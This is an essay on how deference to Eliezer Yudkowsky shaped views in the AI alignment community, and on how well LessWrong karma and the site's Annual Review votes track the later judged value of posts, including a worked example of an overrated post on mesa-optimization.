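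Ben Garfinkel called the examples in his essay cherry-picked and gave himself about a 50% chance of having to correct something. He later conceded a larger gap, which was that the essay never explained why a poor forecasting record should cancel out Yudkowsky's experience. Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had invented many of the arguments. Six bad predictions also can't show that Yudkowsky is a worse forecaster than his peers unless someone searches their old writing for bad predictions too. One commenter was surprised that the forum's rules allowed the post, but others replied that banning it would do more damage to the community.

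### What deference is for

Richard Ngo agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he downvoted the essay. He argued that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly made no big claims, often because they could not have come up with the early ideas. He thought that deference in a new field mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities matter less. He advised assuming that Yudkowsky is overconfident, correcting for it, and giving the corrected view substantial weight.

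Ngo also saw a problem with judging people by how well calibrated they sound. Someone who publishes an independent impression tends to look rash beside someone who has already moved towards the consensus. If readers follow the person who looks careful, they end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring, and original thinkers lose influence. Readers may therefore penalize people who follow the usual advice to report independent impressions.

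Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought this might be right for researchers but not for people who have to allocate money now. For example, a funder might be considering work to prevent a pandemic that could wipe out humanity. That work matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone, which is one possible future in 10,000 if the probability of AI killing everyone is 99.99%, but one in two if it is 50%. Switching from one estimate to the other therefore changes the value of the work by a factor of 5,000.

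Ngo answered with a calculation of his own, about an organization that is valuable only if Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Say that Yudkowsky thinks this 90% likely and Ngo 10%. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, gives him 30% of the weight and gives Ngo the rest arrives at

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This is only about twice Ngo's own figure, so it hardly matters how much the funder defers. Shah called this method of comparing projects crazy. By the same method, if one person thinks the advocates of a health programme are 70% likely to be right and another thinks 50%, their estimates of its value could differ by only a factor of 1.4, however much good it might do.

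Ngo and Shah ended up closer together. Ngo proposed that a funder treat each worldview as a party in a negotiation, where it would get its way on the questions most important to it and concede others. Shah found this reasonable but pointed out that the weight given to each worldview would still matter, since cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget.

Neither Shah nor Ngo was sure what Yudkowsky's estimate was. Shah had heard 99.99% second-hand. Ngo guessed about 95%, because he thought Yudkowsky gave the higher figure only for a future without "miracles". At 95%, Shah's factor of 5,000 falls to 10.

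Ngo also cited, as evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Ngo found this much more compelling than anything in the essay, but it is open to the same doubt Garfinkel had raised. The shift is compelling evidence if those people checked the arguments, but if they moved because Yudkowsky and his admirers sounded confident, counting their agreement mostly means counting his opinion again.

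### Christiano's dissent

Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) at almost the same time. It lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, mostly without argument. He agreed that AI might well take control from humanity, and that there would probably be no consensus about the danger until it was already serious. But he expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments before then, and AI systems to speed up alignment research well before they could overpower anyone. He repeatedly said that Yudkowsky was more confident than his arguments justified. He wrote "I don't see any particular reason to defer to Eliezer at all" about what a realistic plan looks like. In the comments he estimated the chance of losing control to AI at around 20%.

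Christiano also explained what might change his mind. If the past 20 years had confirmed Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to predict some things better than people who lack them, and Christiano offered to make competing predictions. Otherwise, those intuitions had to be judged by arguments that others could examine. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) lists this dispute over what counts as a good argument among three sources of their disagreement. The other two are how suddenly AI will improve and how much to hope for from alignment work on the current kind of AI.

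When *AGI Ruin* came out, one commenter privately wrote a list of disagreements and was later pleased to find that it largely matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the commenter had kept the list private, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano had. Some said yes and blamed Yudkowsky, arguing that people with decent ideas keep them to themselves when a community's most respected member writes that nearly everyone else's work is useless. Others gave different reasons, such as that they were still learning or didn't expect a write-up to be useful.

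A later reviewer of Christiano's post said that most people working on the problem had held views closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's, and mostly still did. If so, *AGI Ruin* may have looked more like the field's consensus than it was. Such silence from people who disagree keeps a cascade going, but Christiano's post alone was enough to bring other disagreements into the open.

LessWrong users ranked Christiano's dissent third among posts from 2022 in the site's Annual Review, where they look back at posts at least a year old. Of the 5,330 posts published that year, 168 reached the final vote. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024) lists *AGI Ruin* first and "Death With Dignity" second. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* came 18th, and a post collecting the DeepMind alignment team's opinions of Yudkowsky's arguments came 116th.

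This is good evidence against the idea that LessWrong suppresses criticism of its founder, but weaker evidence that arguments succeed regardless of who makes them. Voters rated how good or important each post was, so they could favour posts on both sides. Christiano was also one of the five people forum users most often named as guides on AI timelines. A post by an unknown author listing the same 27 disagreements would have been a better test, but the commenter with the private list never published it. "Death With Dignity" came second despite containing few new arguments, which fits Garfinkel's view of Yudkowsky's influence, although voters may simply have valued its candour.

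### Benson-Tilsen on 2016

All of these disputes were about how likely disaster is. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks deference also affected what people did about it. In the 2010s he worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In *The problem of graceful deference*, published in November 2025, he recalls that when people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would explain that a better theory would show what kinds of agents are possible, and so how one might set an AI's values. He now wishes he had first said that he did it mainly because Yudkowsky did, that it seemed interesting, and that he knew mathematics.

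He objects that many people gave explanations like this one, which together looked like many independent judgments. He does not think the explanation itself was false. He blames the resulting "distributed correlated failure" for the field putting too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build AGI. This is awkward for Ngo's view, because these people were deferring about which ideas to take seriously, which is the kind of deference Ngo had defended.

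Benson-Tilsen asks people to say when they are deferring, much as Sam Clarke had proposed for timelines. He does not ask them to stop, since nobody can be an expert on most of the questions that matter to them. Someone who hears "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky does" can examine Yudkowsky's reasons and check that he really thinks X. If people don't say that they are deferring, a critic has to argue with everyone who repeats X. Benson-Tilsen also wishes that people had been more open to approaches that they could not evaluate or would not have been good at themselves.

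A commenter worried that this would make discussion worse, because people who are challenged should give the best argument they know, whether or not it was what convinced them. Benson-Tilsen suggested that people give both the best argument and their actual reason. This should be easy enough with practice, though it requires admitting that one hasn't thought everything through. He acknowledged that people feel pressure to pretend otherwise.

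### Wei Dai's answer

In his post, Benson-Tilsen called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI. Wei Dai found this strange, and listed what he considered Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes:

- He aimed to win by building a safe AI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build one.
- He thought a small team could win that race even while bearing the extra burden of making its AI safe.
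- He expected problems to yield too quickly, including decision theory, which is still far from solved.
- He wrote in a very confident style and did not explicitly push back when people deferred to him too much.
- He concentrated on takeover by misaligned AI and neglected other ways that AI could go wrong.

Dai said these mistakes had seemed obvious to him at the time and that he had written posts and comments arguing against them. He thought anyone planning to spend a career on AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first. The claim about pushing back is disputable, since Garfinkel credits Yudkowsky with often warning against excessive deference. Dai may have been thinking of an earlier period, or may not have found the warnings explicit enough.

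Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions would take at least a career, and that he could not have mastered them when he was starting out. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had also been young when he did much of his strategic thinking, and that later arrivals could build on his work. Dai also suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic decisions but less good at making them, and that people had mistaken one skill for the other. Benson-Tilsen thought that being good at explaining the background was strong evidence of being good at making the decisions, but that even the best available strategist can receive too much deference.

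This exchange ended in Dai's ban, so he never got a full answer to his best question, which was why people had not noticed the mistakes. He wondered whether the cause was youth, a halo effect, Yudkowsky's confident style, or the fact that an organization Yudkowsky founded was paying some of them. Benson-Tilsen called the question good but off-topic. He did say that wanting to defer is human nature, that he had seen his salary as more of an obligation not to defer, and that between roughly 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. If his memory is accurate, he still deferred despite knowing the danger and warning others about it.

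### Deference or agreement?

Benson-Tilsen's evidence that deference caused the neglect of persuasion is mostly his own recollection. It is unusually credible because he gains nothing by it, but it covers one person and he is looking back nine years. His colleagues may have checked Yudkowsky's arguments and agreed with them. They may also have chosen technical work because it suited them. A site full of essays about probability attracts people who like mathematics, and whatever Yudkowsky thought, such people would probably rather prove theorems than lobby governments.

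Agreement is better evidence of copying when few people would have reached the same conclusion alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all researchers defer, and that 90% of those who defer choose to work on decision theory, compared with 15% of those who think for themselves. Someone who chose it then has an 86% chance of having deferred. Suppose also that 90% of those who defer accept that advanced AI could be dangerous, as do 80% of the others. Someone who accepts this has only a 53% chance of having deferred, barely above the 50% for researchers overall.

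Working on decision theory looks like an unusual choice, but the 15% is a guess and the true figure could be higher. Dai also worked on it, and he evidently did not get his strategy from Yudkowsky. Doubt about persuasion is even less unusual. Yudkowsky gave a reason for it in *AGI Ruin*. Christiano, though he disagreed with Yudkowsky on 27 other points, also thought that a policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of international cooperation that has often failed. Still, Christiano gave ordinary policy work a much better chance than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival. So someone could accept the argument that persuasion is difficult and still think more people should try it.

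Yudkowsky's changes of mind would make a better test of deference. If his reasons stay the same but his conclusion changes, people who move with him are probably deferring. "Death With Dignity" came close to this, but nobody seems to have recorded readers' estimates before and after. Another opportunity came in 2024, when MIRI made public communication and policy change its top priority. MIRI explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (MIRI, 2024) that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to stop frontier AI development. People who took up advocacy only after this may have been following MIRI or reacting to the same rapid progress in AI.

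Some people had certainly reached this view earlier. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update had hoped for the change for a while, and *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in 2022, came fourth in that year's Review, just behind a post by Christiano. Whatever held the idea back in 2016 had weakened by 2022. It is also hard to know how much harm the delay did, because a campaign against AGI in 2016 would have had to persuade a public that had barely heard of it.

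HCH would remove the part of this that depends on status. Suppose Hugh is a young researcher in 2016 who has read the Sequences. A copy of Hugh loses no status by replying "mostly because Yudkowsky thinks so", which is what Benson-Tilsen wants people to say. The tree can also devote a career's worth of work to each question that Benson-Tilsen had no time for.

But Hugh has to think of asking them. Every copy has read the same essays and learned from them to see alignment as a technical problem. A copy asked "Which technical research is most valuable?" will probably answer without mentioning that persuasion might be more valuable. If Yudkowsky were the human in HCH, the copies would have his blind spots instead. Dai's objections would enter the tree only if Hugh had already read them and taken them seriously. Everyone could read them on LessWrong, but by Benson-Tilsen's account most of the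 field still followed Yudkowsky.

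## The annual Review: does later judgment agree with karma?

A post collects most of its karma while it is new. In LessWrong's Annual Review, users vote on which posts from an earlier year proved valuable. This is the closest either site comes to a considered judgment. Every LessWrong post in the Review also has a karma score, so comparing the two gives a rough test of how well early karma predicts later judgment.

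*The LessWrong 2018 Review* announced the first annual Review in November 2019 and explained why the site's team wanted it. Comments and votes were pushing authors towards clickbait and controversy. Rigorous posts often drew few comments, because they left less to criticise and took more expertise to respond to. People also tended to forget posts once they left the front page. The team did not know whether a crowd or a few trusted thinkers would judge better, but it was confident that the posts should be old, because new posts often feel exciting, and a year later readers can ask whether they have actually used the idea.

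The first Review had three stages. Users with at least 1,000 karma spent a week or so nominating posts and saying how each had been useful in the long term. Anyone could then spend a month writing reviews, while authors replied or revised their posts. Finally, users with at least 1,000 karma voted. The best posts would go into a printed book, and authors and reviewers could win cash prizes.

Each voter had a budget of 500 points, and each extra unit of vote strength used more points than the last. A vote of strength 30 used 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 points, which left only 35 for all other posts. The budget made people compare posts with each other in a way that karma does not, because an ordinary strong upvote doesn't use up a budget.

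### The first results

Of 430 eligible users, 59 voted on 75 posts, and 39 people wrote 120 reviews. "Embedded Agents" by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant won with 209 points. It covers the theoretical problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem" came second with 183 points.

The ranking was fairly noisy below the top. The median post received 17 votes, and the organizers estimated that a change of 10 to 15 points, which two or three voters could easily cause, would move a post about ten places. They also forgot to shuffle the ballot, so for the first half of the voting period every voter saw the posts in the same order. During that time, 15–30% more people voted on the posts near the top, so position on the page affected even a vote designed to correct for its influence.

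### Comparing the votes with karma

A reader calculated a correlation of 0.355 between the posts' karma and their Review scores. The correlation rose to 0.425 without one post, "Affordance Widths", that did extremely badly for unusual reasons. Squaring these numbers shows that karma accounted for about 13% of the variation in Review scores, or 18% without the outlier. With only 75 posts, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation is wide, from about 0.14 to 0.54.

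Another reader saw in the plot a decent relation up to about 150 karma but little beyond that, and called this weak evidence of information cascades. If early votes attract more votes, the highest totals should owe the most to luck, and extra karma at the top should poorly predict what people think later. A third reader thought the relation held all the way up, apart from three outliers.

Very few posts were at the top, as this sample of the highest-scoring posts of 2018 shows. The karma figures come from a later date, so the Review may have raised some of them.

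| Post | Published | Karma | Place among 75 in the Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arbital postmortem" | January | 228 | Not on the ballot |
| "My attempt to explain Looking, insight meditation, and enlightenment in non-mysterious terms" | March | 223 | 27th |
| "Embedded Agents" | October | 222 | 1st |
| "A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy" | January | 217 | 19th |
| "The Rocket Alignment Problem" | October | 217 | 2nd |
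| "Noticing the Taste of Lotus" | April | 204 | 31st |
| "Babble" | January | 201 | 9th |
| "Spaghetti Towers" | December | 200 | 35th |

All seven posts that reached the ballot finished in the top half. High karma was therefore a reasonable sign that people would still value a post later, but it did little to predict which of these posts they would value most.

Cascades could produce this pattern, but so could a change in the voting system, among other things. Until 1 June 2018, every vote automatically counted at the voter's full strength. Afterwards, most votes were normal ones worth a point or two, so a post needed less enthusiasm to reach 200 in January than in October. In the table, the two posts from October came first and second, while the best of the earlier ones came ninth. The change could explain this without any herding, although "Spaghetti Towers" doesn't fit and seven posts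 are too few to settle the question. The team planned to recalculate old scores with the new vote strengths, which would have been a much better check.

Selection also makes the correlation weaker than it would be across all 1,703 posts from that year. A popular post may be nominated because many people read it, whereas an obscure one needs somebody who found it exceptionally useful, so the low-karma posts on the ballot were unusually good for their karma.

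The small number of voters has a similar effect, because random noise in a measure lowers its correlation with anything else. If a second group of 59 voters had produced scores that correlated 0.7 with the first group's, the underlying correlation with karma would be 0.425/√0.7, or about 0.51. The 0.7 is a guess, but the true agreement between karma and the Review must have been somewhat higher than the raw 0.425.

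Reading habits, by contrast, may raise the correlation. Users mostly voted on posts they had read, and they were more likely to have read posts with high karma. The announcement also gave nominators a list of the year's posts sorted by karma. Positive votes outnumbered negative ones by almost five to one, so a widely read post would usually get a higher total than a less widely read post that its readers liked just as much. Some of the correlation may therefore exist because karma and Review totals both partly reflect how many people read a post.

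The fading relation has many possible explanations, so it is very weak evidence of cascades. LessWrong has the records for a better test. If cascades matter, posts that happened to get a strong upvote in their first hour should later do worse in the Review than other posts with the same final karma. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

Oliver Habryka regarded the low correlation with karma in the first two Reviews as a sign that they were worth the effort. He is right that a Review would add little if it merely reproduced the karma ranking, but a random ranking would have had an even lower correlation. Showing that the Review improves on karma would require independent evidence that the posts it promotes are better.

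### Betting on the Review

The site later added betting markets on the Review's results, which kave (2024) introduced in *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages*. When a post reaches 100 karma, a program opens a market on the website Manifold, where people bet play money on whether the post will finish in the Review's top 50. Each market starts at 14%, because about 50 posts win and 364 posts from 2024 had at least 100 karma.

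*The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents* explains how to profit from this. Its author bet against posts whose titles showed they would not last, such as fundraisers, April Fools' jokes, an announcement of Daniel Kahneman's death and a list of project ideas for new researchers. People had upvoted the obituary out of sadness and the fundraiser out of support, but few would nominate either as one of the year's best posts. The author was willing to give 99% odds on some of these bets.

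This is evidence about why karma and the Review disagree. If someone can tell from a popular post's title that it will not do well in the Review, its voters probably weren't misled by each other but were answering a different question from the Review's. The site allows this, since it tells users to upvote what they want to see more of. The top karma post of 2018, a post-mortem of the website that hosted Christiano's early essay on considered judgment, may have been another case.

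The markets are less informative about ordinary arguments. Many had no human traders when the author looked, so their 14% was the starting price. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists three markets on 2024 posts at 2%, 6% and 9%, with five or six traders each. The posts were an event announcement, an overview of one donor's giving and an explanation of a drug. A better test would take the alignment posts with more than 100 karma and check whether traders could predict, soon after publication, which ones readers would stop believing.

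In one respect, the markets resemble the variant of HCH in which traders predict a person's judgment after consultation. Here, traders predict what a few hundred forum users will think a year or more later. A trader who notices that a popular argument is wrong makes money only if those users notice too.

### "Affordance Widths"

The post that upset the correlation, *Affordance Widths*, is about why the same advice suits some people and not others. Someone who is too timid looks weak, and someone who is too assertive looks arrogant, but most people have a comfortable range in between. For others, the behaviour that looks weak overlaps with the behaviour that looks arrogant, so people will criticise them for one fault or both whatever they do. A commenter gave the example of women in offices, whose colleagues may dislike a level of assertiveness they would accept from a man.

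By the time of the Review, LessWrong had banned the author, who faced allegations of sexual harassment. A moderator asked reviewers to consider whether the idea was useful and to set aside the site's reputation, and promised a disclaimer if the post went into the book. Some reviewers did so. One thought the concept was valuable but badly explained, with no definition and too much pity for the unluckiest character. Another found the post insightful on both readings but realised they had never used the idea in between, which a year's delay can reveal.

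Another reviewer believed that nobody could judge the post properly without knowing who wrote it. They thought the author used stories like this one to explain away advice and make helpers feel guilty, so they saw a trap in the post's assumption that people must choose how much of some behaviour to show, when they should be looking for a third option. Knowing the author helped this reviewer find the flaw, but once they had described it, other readers could check it without knowing anything about him.

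The post ended on −142, while the next lowest had −10. One voter later explained in the comments on *Reviewing the Review*, an organizer's assessment of the project, that they thought the essay was mediocre and had voted it down heavily because of its author. They said the essay seemed designed to justify his behaviour, and they thought honouring it would send a terrible message to women and other vulnerable people interested in the site. Their first public argument had been about the site's reputation, because they expected more people to accept it.

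The organizer did not blame this voter, since voters were in effect deciding whether a post belonged in a book. But the organizer doubted that a review with the author's name removed would have produced anything like −140, and suspected a milder version of the same problem elsewhere. To the organizer, the vote had felt more like ranking posts by prestige than by truth or usefulness. If dislike of an author can lower a post's score by more than a hundred points, admiration can presumably raise it by a few dozen, which would be much harder to notice.

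The team originally planned to ask voters separately which posts were useful and which were "epistemically sound". It dropped the plan because both answers would have affected the book, which would have given strategic voters an advantage over honest ones. The organizer hoped to separate the questions the following year, but voters in the 2022 Review still gave each post a single rating of "good", "important" or "extremely important", with no obvious way to rate an influential post whose conclusion was false.

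### How alignment posts have fared

Alignment posts have done well from the start. These are some of the highest and lowest in four of the Reviews:

| Posts from | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "Embedded Agents" (1st); Christiano's "Arguments about fast takeoff" (4th) | "Metaphilosophical competence can't be disentangled from alignment" (70th of 75) |
| 2019 | Christiano's "What failure looks like" (1st); "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2nd) | "The AI Timelines Scam" (114th of 116) |
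| 2022 | Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (1st); "Reward is not the optimization target" (5th) | "Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1" (157th of 168) |
| 2023 | "AI Control" (1st); the *AI Timelines* dialogue (9th) | "There are no coherence theorems" (200th of more than 200) |

The 2019 figures count only voters with at least 1,000 karma. The 2022 figures come from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, and the 2023 figures from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*.

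Low scores do not always mean that voters disliked a conclusion. The post on coherence theorems criticised the argument that any sufficiently capable agent must behave as though it were maximizing something. "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior" criticised the same line of thought, yet came 13th among the posts of 2018. It argued that any behaviour can be described as maximizing something, so the description does not show that an agent has goals. One reviewer thought the main claim was true and proven in the first section, but found the title less accurate because some coherence arguments do imply a degree of goal-direction.

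The written reviews sometimes explained what was wrong with a post, which votes alone cannot do. Richard Ngo's "Realism about rationality" argued that nobody should expect a clean mathematical theory of rationality. One reviewer had come to think it unfit for its purpose, because he and two others had argued about it at length and then found that they meant different things by the title. Another said it attacked a straw man. The post tied for 55th, and one voter spent 465 points against it. TurnTrout reviewed his own post on measuring an AI's impact and decided that it had explained the idea badly. He was already writing a replacement, "Reframing Impact". The original tied for 62nd, and the replacement was in the top 30 the next year.

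Reviews help only if someone writes them. After the vote on the posts of 2019, one user was dismayed that "Thoughts on Human Models", which warned against building AI systems that model people, had come joint 76th. He considered it one of the five or so most important posts for AI safety in five years. But he hadn't reviewed it, because he was not an alignment researcher, worked with one of its authors, and thought his opinion alone should carry little weight. This kind of modesty keeps a cascade going, because other voters never learn of an independent impression. Scott Garrabrant, one of the post's authors, then realised during the discussion that the post had probably failed to convey his real reason for the warning. He explained it there, and an alignment researcher debated it with him in detail, too late to affect the vote.

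### Who should judge alignment research?

*Reviewing the Review* also suggested a separate Review for alignment, which might cover work published outside the forums. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, objected strongly. He divided the field into two camps, one close to Yudkowsky's institute and the other containing most researchers at universities and AI companies, and said that the Alignment Forum mainly represented the first. He could think of only one person at OpenAI and one at DeepMind who were really part of the forum. He expected each camp's ratings of the other's work to say little about its usefulness, as if biologists decided which physics papers to publish, but thought newcomers would believe the ratings anyway. He wrote that "X-risk research should be accountable to reality" and did not think a forum vote was a good substitute for that.

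Another participant asked why he did not trust people to judge ideas on their merits and answer bad ones with counterarguments. He replied that he had counterarguments but not unlimited time. He added that a non-expert who sees fifty experts on one side and one on the other should usually side with the fifty, even if the lone expert's case seems convincing. This is sensible advice if the fifty reached their views independently, but a newcomer could not learn from a Review ranking whether they had.

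The organizer thought a survey might attract researchers who dislike arguing online. The objector expected those researchers to reply that a survey was not worth their time. If he was right, the Review cannot easily recruit the varied judges who would make it more reliable.

The first Review shows how much the choice of judges can matter. Alignment Forum users put the same four posts at the top as the full electorate, which is not surprising because their votes were part of the total. But a technical question about whether the simplest circuit for a task could contain a hidden optimizer ranked tenth among Alignment Forum users and joint 38th overall.

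### The electorate today

The Review has grown from 39 reviewers and 59 voters in its first year to 94 reviewers and 363 voters in the Review of 2024 posts. Any post can now advance if it gets two positive preliminary votes, and people no longer need 1,000 karma to take part. Users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts from 2024, and 196 of those received at least one review and a positive total. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports 100 reviewers and 209 posts that met the same standard. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith won the Review of 2024 posts and had six posts in the top 50.

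These figures overstate how many people compared the year's work as a whole, since only 135 of the 363 voters rated six or more posts. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of that Review, complained that most people could not use all 500 points and that the most active users would therefore have more influence.

The organizers also multiplied each vote by its caster's strong-vote power, as they had the year before. In the 2022 Review, people with at least 1,000 karma made up 36% of voters and cast 56% of the votes. If each vote had counted at even the minimum strong-vote value for its caster's karma bracket, that group's share would have been about 76%, and the 24 voters with more than 10,000 karma would have had 29%. A voter's past popularity thus affects the Review through much the same weights as it affects ordinary karma voting.

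More time should still help. By the time of the Review, the early score has stopped pushing a post up the front page, and readers know whether they have used the idea. There will also be new evidence about some claims about AI. But if voters shared a mistaken assumption when they first read a post, the reviews are the only part of the procedure that prompts them to question it. After the first Review, one organizer said that several reviews had substantially changed his mind. After the Review of 2024 posts, an organizer said that few reviews had influenced his votes, and that one of those few came from the reviewer LessWrong's voters disagreed with most.

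Checking facts was harder still. *Reviewing the Review* notes that nobody had investigated some posts' empirical claims, because this would take a lot of work for too little reward. The organizer had no strong sense that the first Review had settled any debates. In HCH, Hugh could give each such claim to a copy of himself with nothing else to do, but he would still lack the results of any experiment that nobody had run.

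HCH also suggests testing whether repeating the Review would leave its judgments unchanged. The first announcement said that future Reviews might reconsider posts from earlier ones, in case the field had something like a replication crisis. A second vote on the 2018 posts, with new reviews and the old rankings hidden, would show how many of the first Review's choices were stable, but nobody seems to have held one.

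## Writing for the audience: which ideas win votes

The Review gives LessWrong's readers more time, but they are largely the same readers, so if most of them can't see a mistake in the first week, they may still miss it a year later. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who often writes on LessWrong, thinks every research field has this problem. In his 2024 essay "The Median Researcher Problem", he argued that the ideas that spread in a field are mostly the ones its median researchers can appreciate, whatever its best researchers think of them.

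### The median researcher

Ideas spread when people repeat, cite and teach them, and most of those people are about average for their field. Wentworth's example is a field where most researchers have a poor grasp of statistics. The best researchers can tell that an exciting result is probably noise, but the others outnumber them and keep citing it. He thought the replication crisis, in which researchers repeated many published experiments in psychology and other fields and failed to get the same results, had followed this pattern. People had complained about bad statistical practice since at least the 1950s, but their colleagues had carried on as before.

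He was more hopeful about small groups. He thought the average member of an unusually able and well-informed community would pass on better ideas, so the community could fairly easily outperform a whole field. He gave LessWrong as an example because he thought its norms required nearly everyone to know some statistics and economics. Several readers disagreed. One said that a person could easily earn plenty of karma there without knowing either subject, and another distrusted any theory implying that its author's friends were smarter than everyone else.

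Other readers thought that average researchers can recognize good work even if they can't produce it. A mediocre engineer can see whose aeroplane flies and copy that person's methods. Microwave ovens and satellite navigation rely on physicists' theories, so a bad mistake would soon be obvious. But in psychology, telling a good study from a bad one takes much the same skill as running a good one. Wentworth's argument is therefore most plausible where bad work doesn't visibly fail, which is true of most conceptual work on alignment. One commenter worried less about fields that have had a replication crisis than about fields that could never have one, and thought LessWrong sometimes came close to being one of the latter.

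Another objection is that the median hardly matters if a few people have most of the influence. The head of a large laboratory decides how dozens of others work and trains students who go on to run laboratories. These leaders may also know what is wrong. One commenter recalled a researcher who said, before the crisis, that their work rested on shaky foundations but that this was how the game was played. Cleverer researchers would not necessarily solve this, because it is a problem of incentives.

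LessWrong deliberately gives some users' votes more weight. This would protect the site from the median reader's misjudgments if those users could see when a post was wrong and were willing to vote it down.

The strongest objection to the hopeful conclusion is that if the average psychologist's taste determines what spreads in psychology, the average LessWrong user's taste presumably determines what spreads on LessWrong. One of the site's developers replied that a small group can choose its members, whereas a large field has to follow incentives that nobody in particular controls. The objector answered that social psychologists had mostly controlled who entered their field, and this hadn't prevented the problem. The objector conceded that a group could do better if it was so small that one person with good judgment picked everyone. That arrangement is close to HCH, where somebody picks a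 single person and copies him.

### What 80% of readers can judge

Even a very able reader cannot judge a post outside their own subject. Two members of the team behind the EA Forum, which runs on LessWrong's software, noticed that this favors posts on topics everyone there has an opinion about, such as the effective altruism community itself. All ten of the highest-karma posts there in 2022 were about the community, although such posts received less than a third of the karma overall. The team members imagined an author who explains a problem with clinical trials and gets a little appreciation and a few questions, then quickly writes a post about the site's font and gets a lot of karma. If this keeps happening, the author may start to think that the community cares most about fonts.

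Suppose 1,000 people open each of two posts. The first is on a subject that 80% of them can judge, and the second is on a specialist subject that 10% can judge. Everyone who can judge a post likes it and gives it a normal vote worth 2 points, and the rest don't vote. Also suppose the specialist post is twenty times as useful to each person who can follow it.

| | Broad post | Specialist post |
|---|---|---|
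| Readers who can judge it | 800 | 100 |
| Karma | 1,600 | 200 |
| Usefulness to each of those readers | 1 | 20 |
| Total usefulness | 800 | 2,000 |

The specialist post does two and a half times as much good but gets an eighth of the karma. Even if all 100 specialists have just over 1,000 karma and vote strongly, their post gets 600 points, which is still far behind. To match the other post, each specialist would need a vote worth 16 points, which LessWrong gives only to people with 500,000 karma.

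Even if only 57% of the people who can judge the broad post vote it up and the other 43% vote it down, it finishes with 224 points and beats a specialist post that convinced every qualified reader. A commenter on the EA Forum complained that 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes count the same as 20 upvotes and no downvotes, and suggested that the formula take account of the percentage of upvotes. This would put the specialist post first, but it would also push down anything controversial, including unpopular arguments that are right.

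The karma gap also gives broad posts more attention. With the Hacker News constants in the ranking formula, and assuming votes arrive early, if a specialist post drops off the front page after 10 hours, a broad one would stay for about 36 and collect more votes in the extra day.

One reader of the EA Forum thought this was mostly fine, because she took high karma as a sign that a post was accessible as well as interesting. She accepted that the system missed many good specialist posts, but thought it rarely promoted bad ones. She seems to be right that it misses good posts. When the EA Forum held a vote on the best writing of the previous decade, more than half of the entries were not among the 371 posts with the most karma. Her claim that the system rarely promotes bad posts is more doubtful.

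### Shah's examples

Rohin Shah wrote on the EA Forum that once or twice a month he saw a fairly highly upvoted post that was basically wrong. He meant that the reasoning failed given what the author probably knew, not that he disliked the conclusion or that the author had missed facts they could not have known. He listed examples from both the EA Forum and LessWrong, and graded the EA Forum ones by how clear the failure was. He sometimes explained the problem in a comment, but this took work, so readers could not assume that a post without such a comment was sound.

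In response to the warning, another user picked 20 high-karma posts at random and guessed that Shah would find serious problems in about 30% of such posts, with a range of 10% to 50%. This is one person's guess about another's opinion, so it deserves little weight. Shah had better evidence. A post's karma sometimes began to fall after he commented, which suggests that voters had missed the error and cared about it once they knew.

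One of his examples concerned social media recommendation systems rather than alignment, and part of that disagreement was over how far to trust news articles. The alignment case he argued in most detail was *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020), a post about research at DeepMind. The researchers had trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices. After they stopped changing the network, it could still learn to do better at new tasks of the same kind. Many readers took this as evidence for *mesa-optimization*, the worry that training an AI system may produce one that runs its own search for ways to reach a goal, possibly not the goal its developers intended.

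Shah replied that anyone who knew the basic theory would have expected the result. The tasks were like choosing between slot machines. Suppose one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they swap places at random before each session. A player who always picks the left machine wins half the time. A player who tries both and then sticks with the better one wins almost 80% of the time in a long session. Training favours whatever wins more, so it will produce a player who remembers earlier payouts and acts on them. One can call this "learning", but it doesn't show what is going on inside the network, and it should not make anyone more worried.

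The post then had 58 points on the Alignment Forum, the most any post had received there, although four others were so close that the order meant little. The Alignment Forum is the specialists' site, so its median voter should have been better placed to judge the post. Shah later estimated a 98% chance that most of the upvoters had missed its point.

Still, Wentworth's theory explains only part of this, because some people had noticed. One user had already made part of Shah's argument in the comments. Evan Hubinger, who led the paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimization", had privately told a colleague that the result was neither new nor evidence about the network's internal structure. He upvoted the post anyway, and did not comment because he felt he would only be repeating himself. The moderator who curated the post then relied on two colleagues' judgment, partly because he hadn't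 seen much disagreement, so Hubinger's silence helped make the post look sound.

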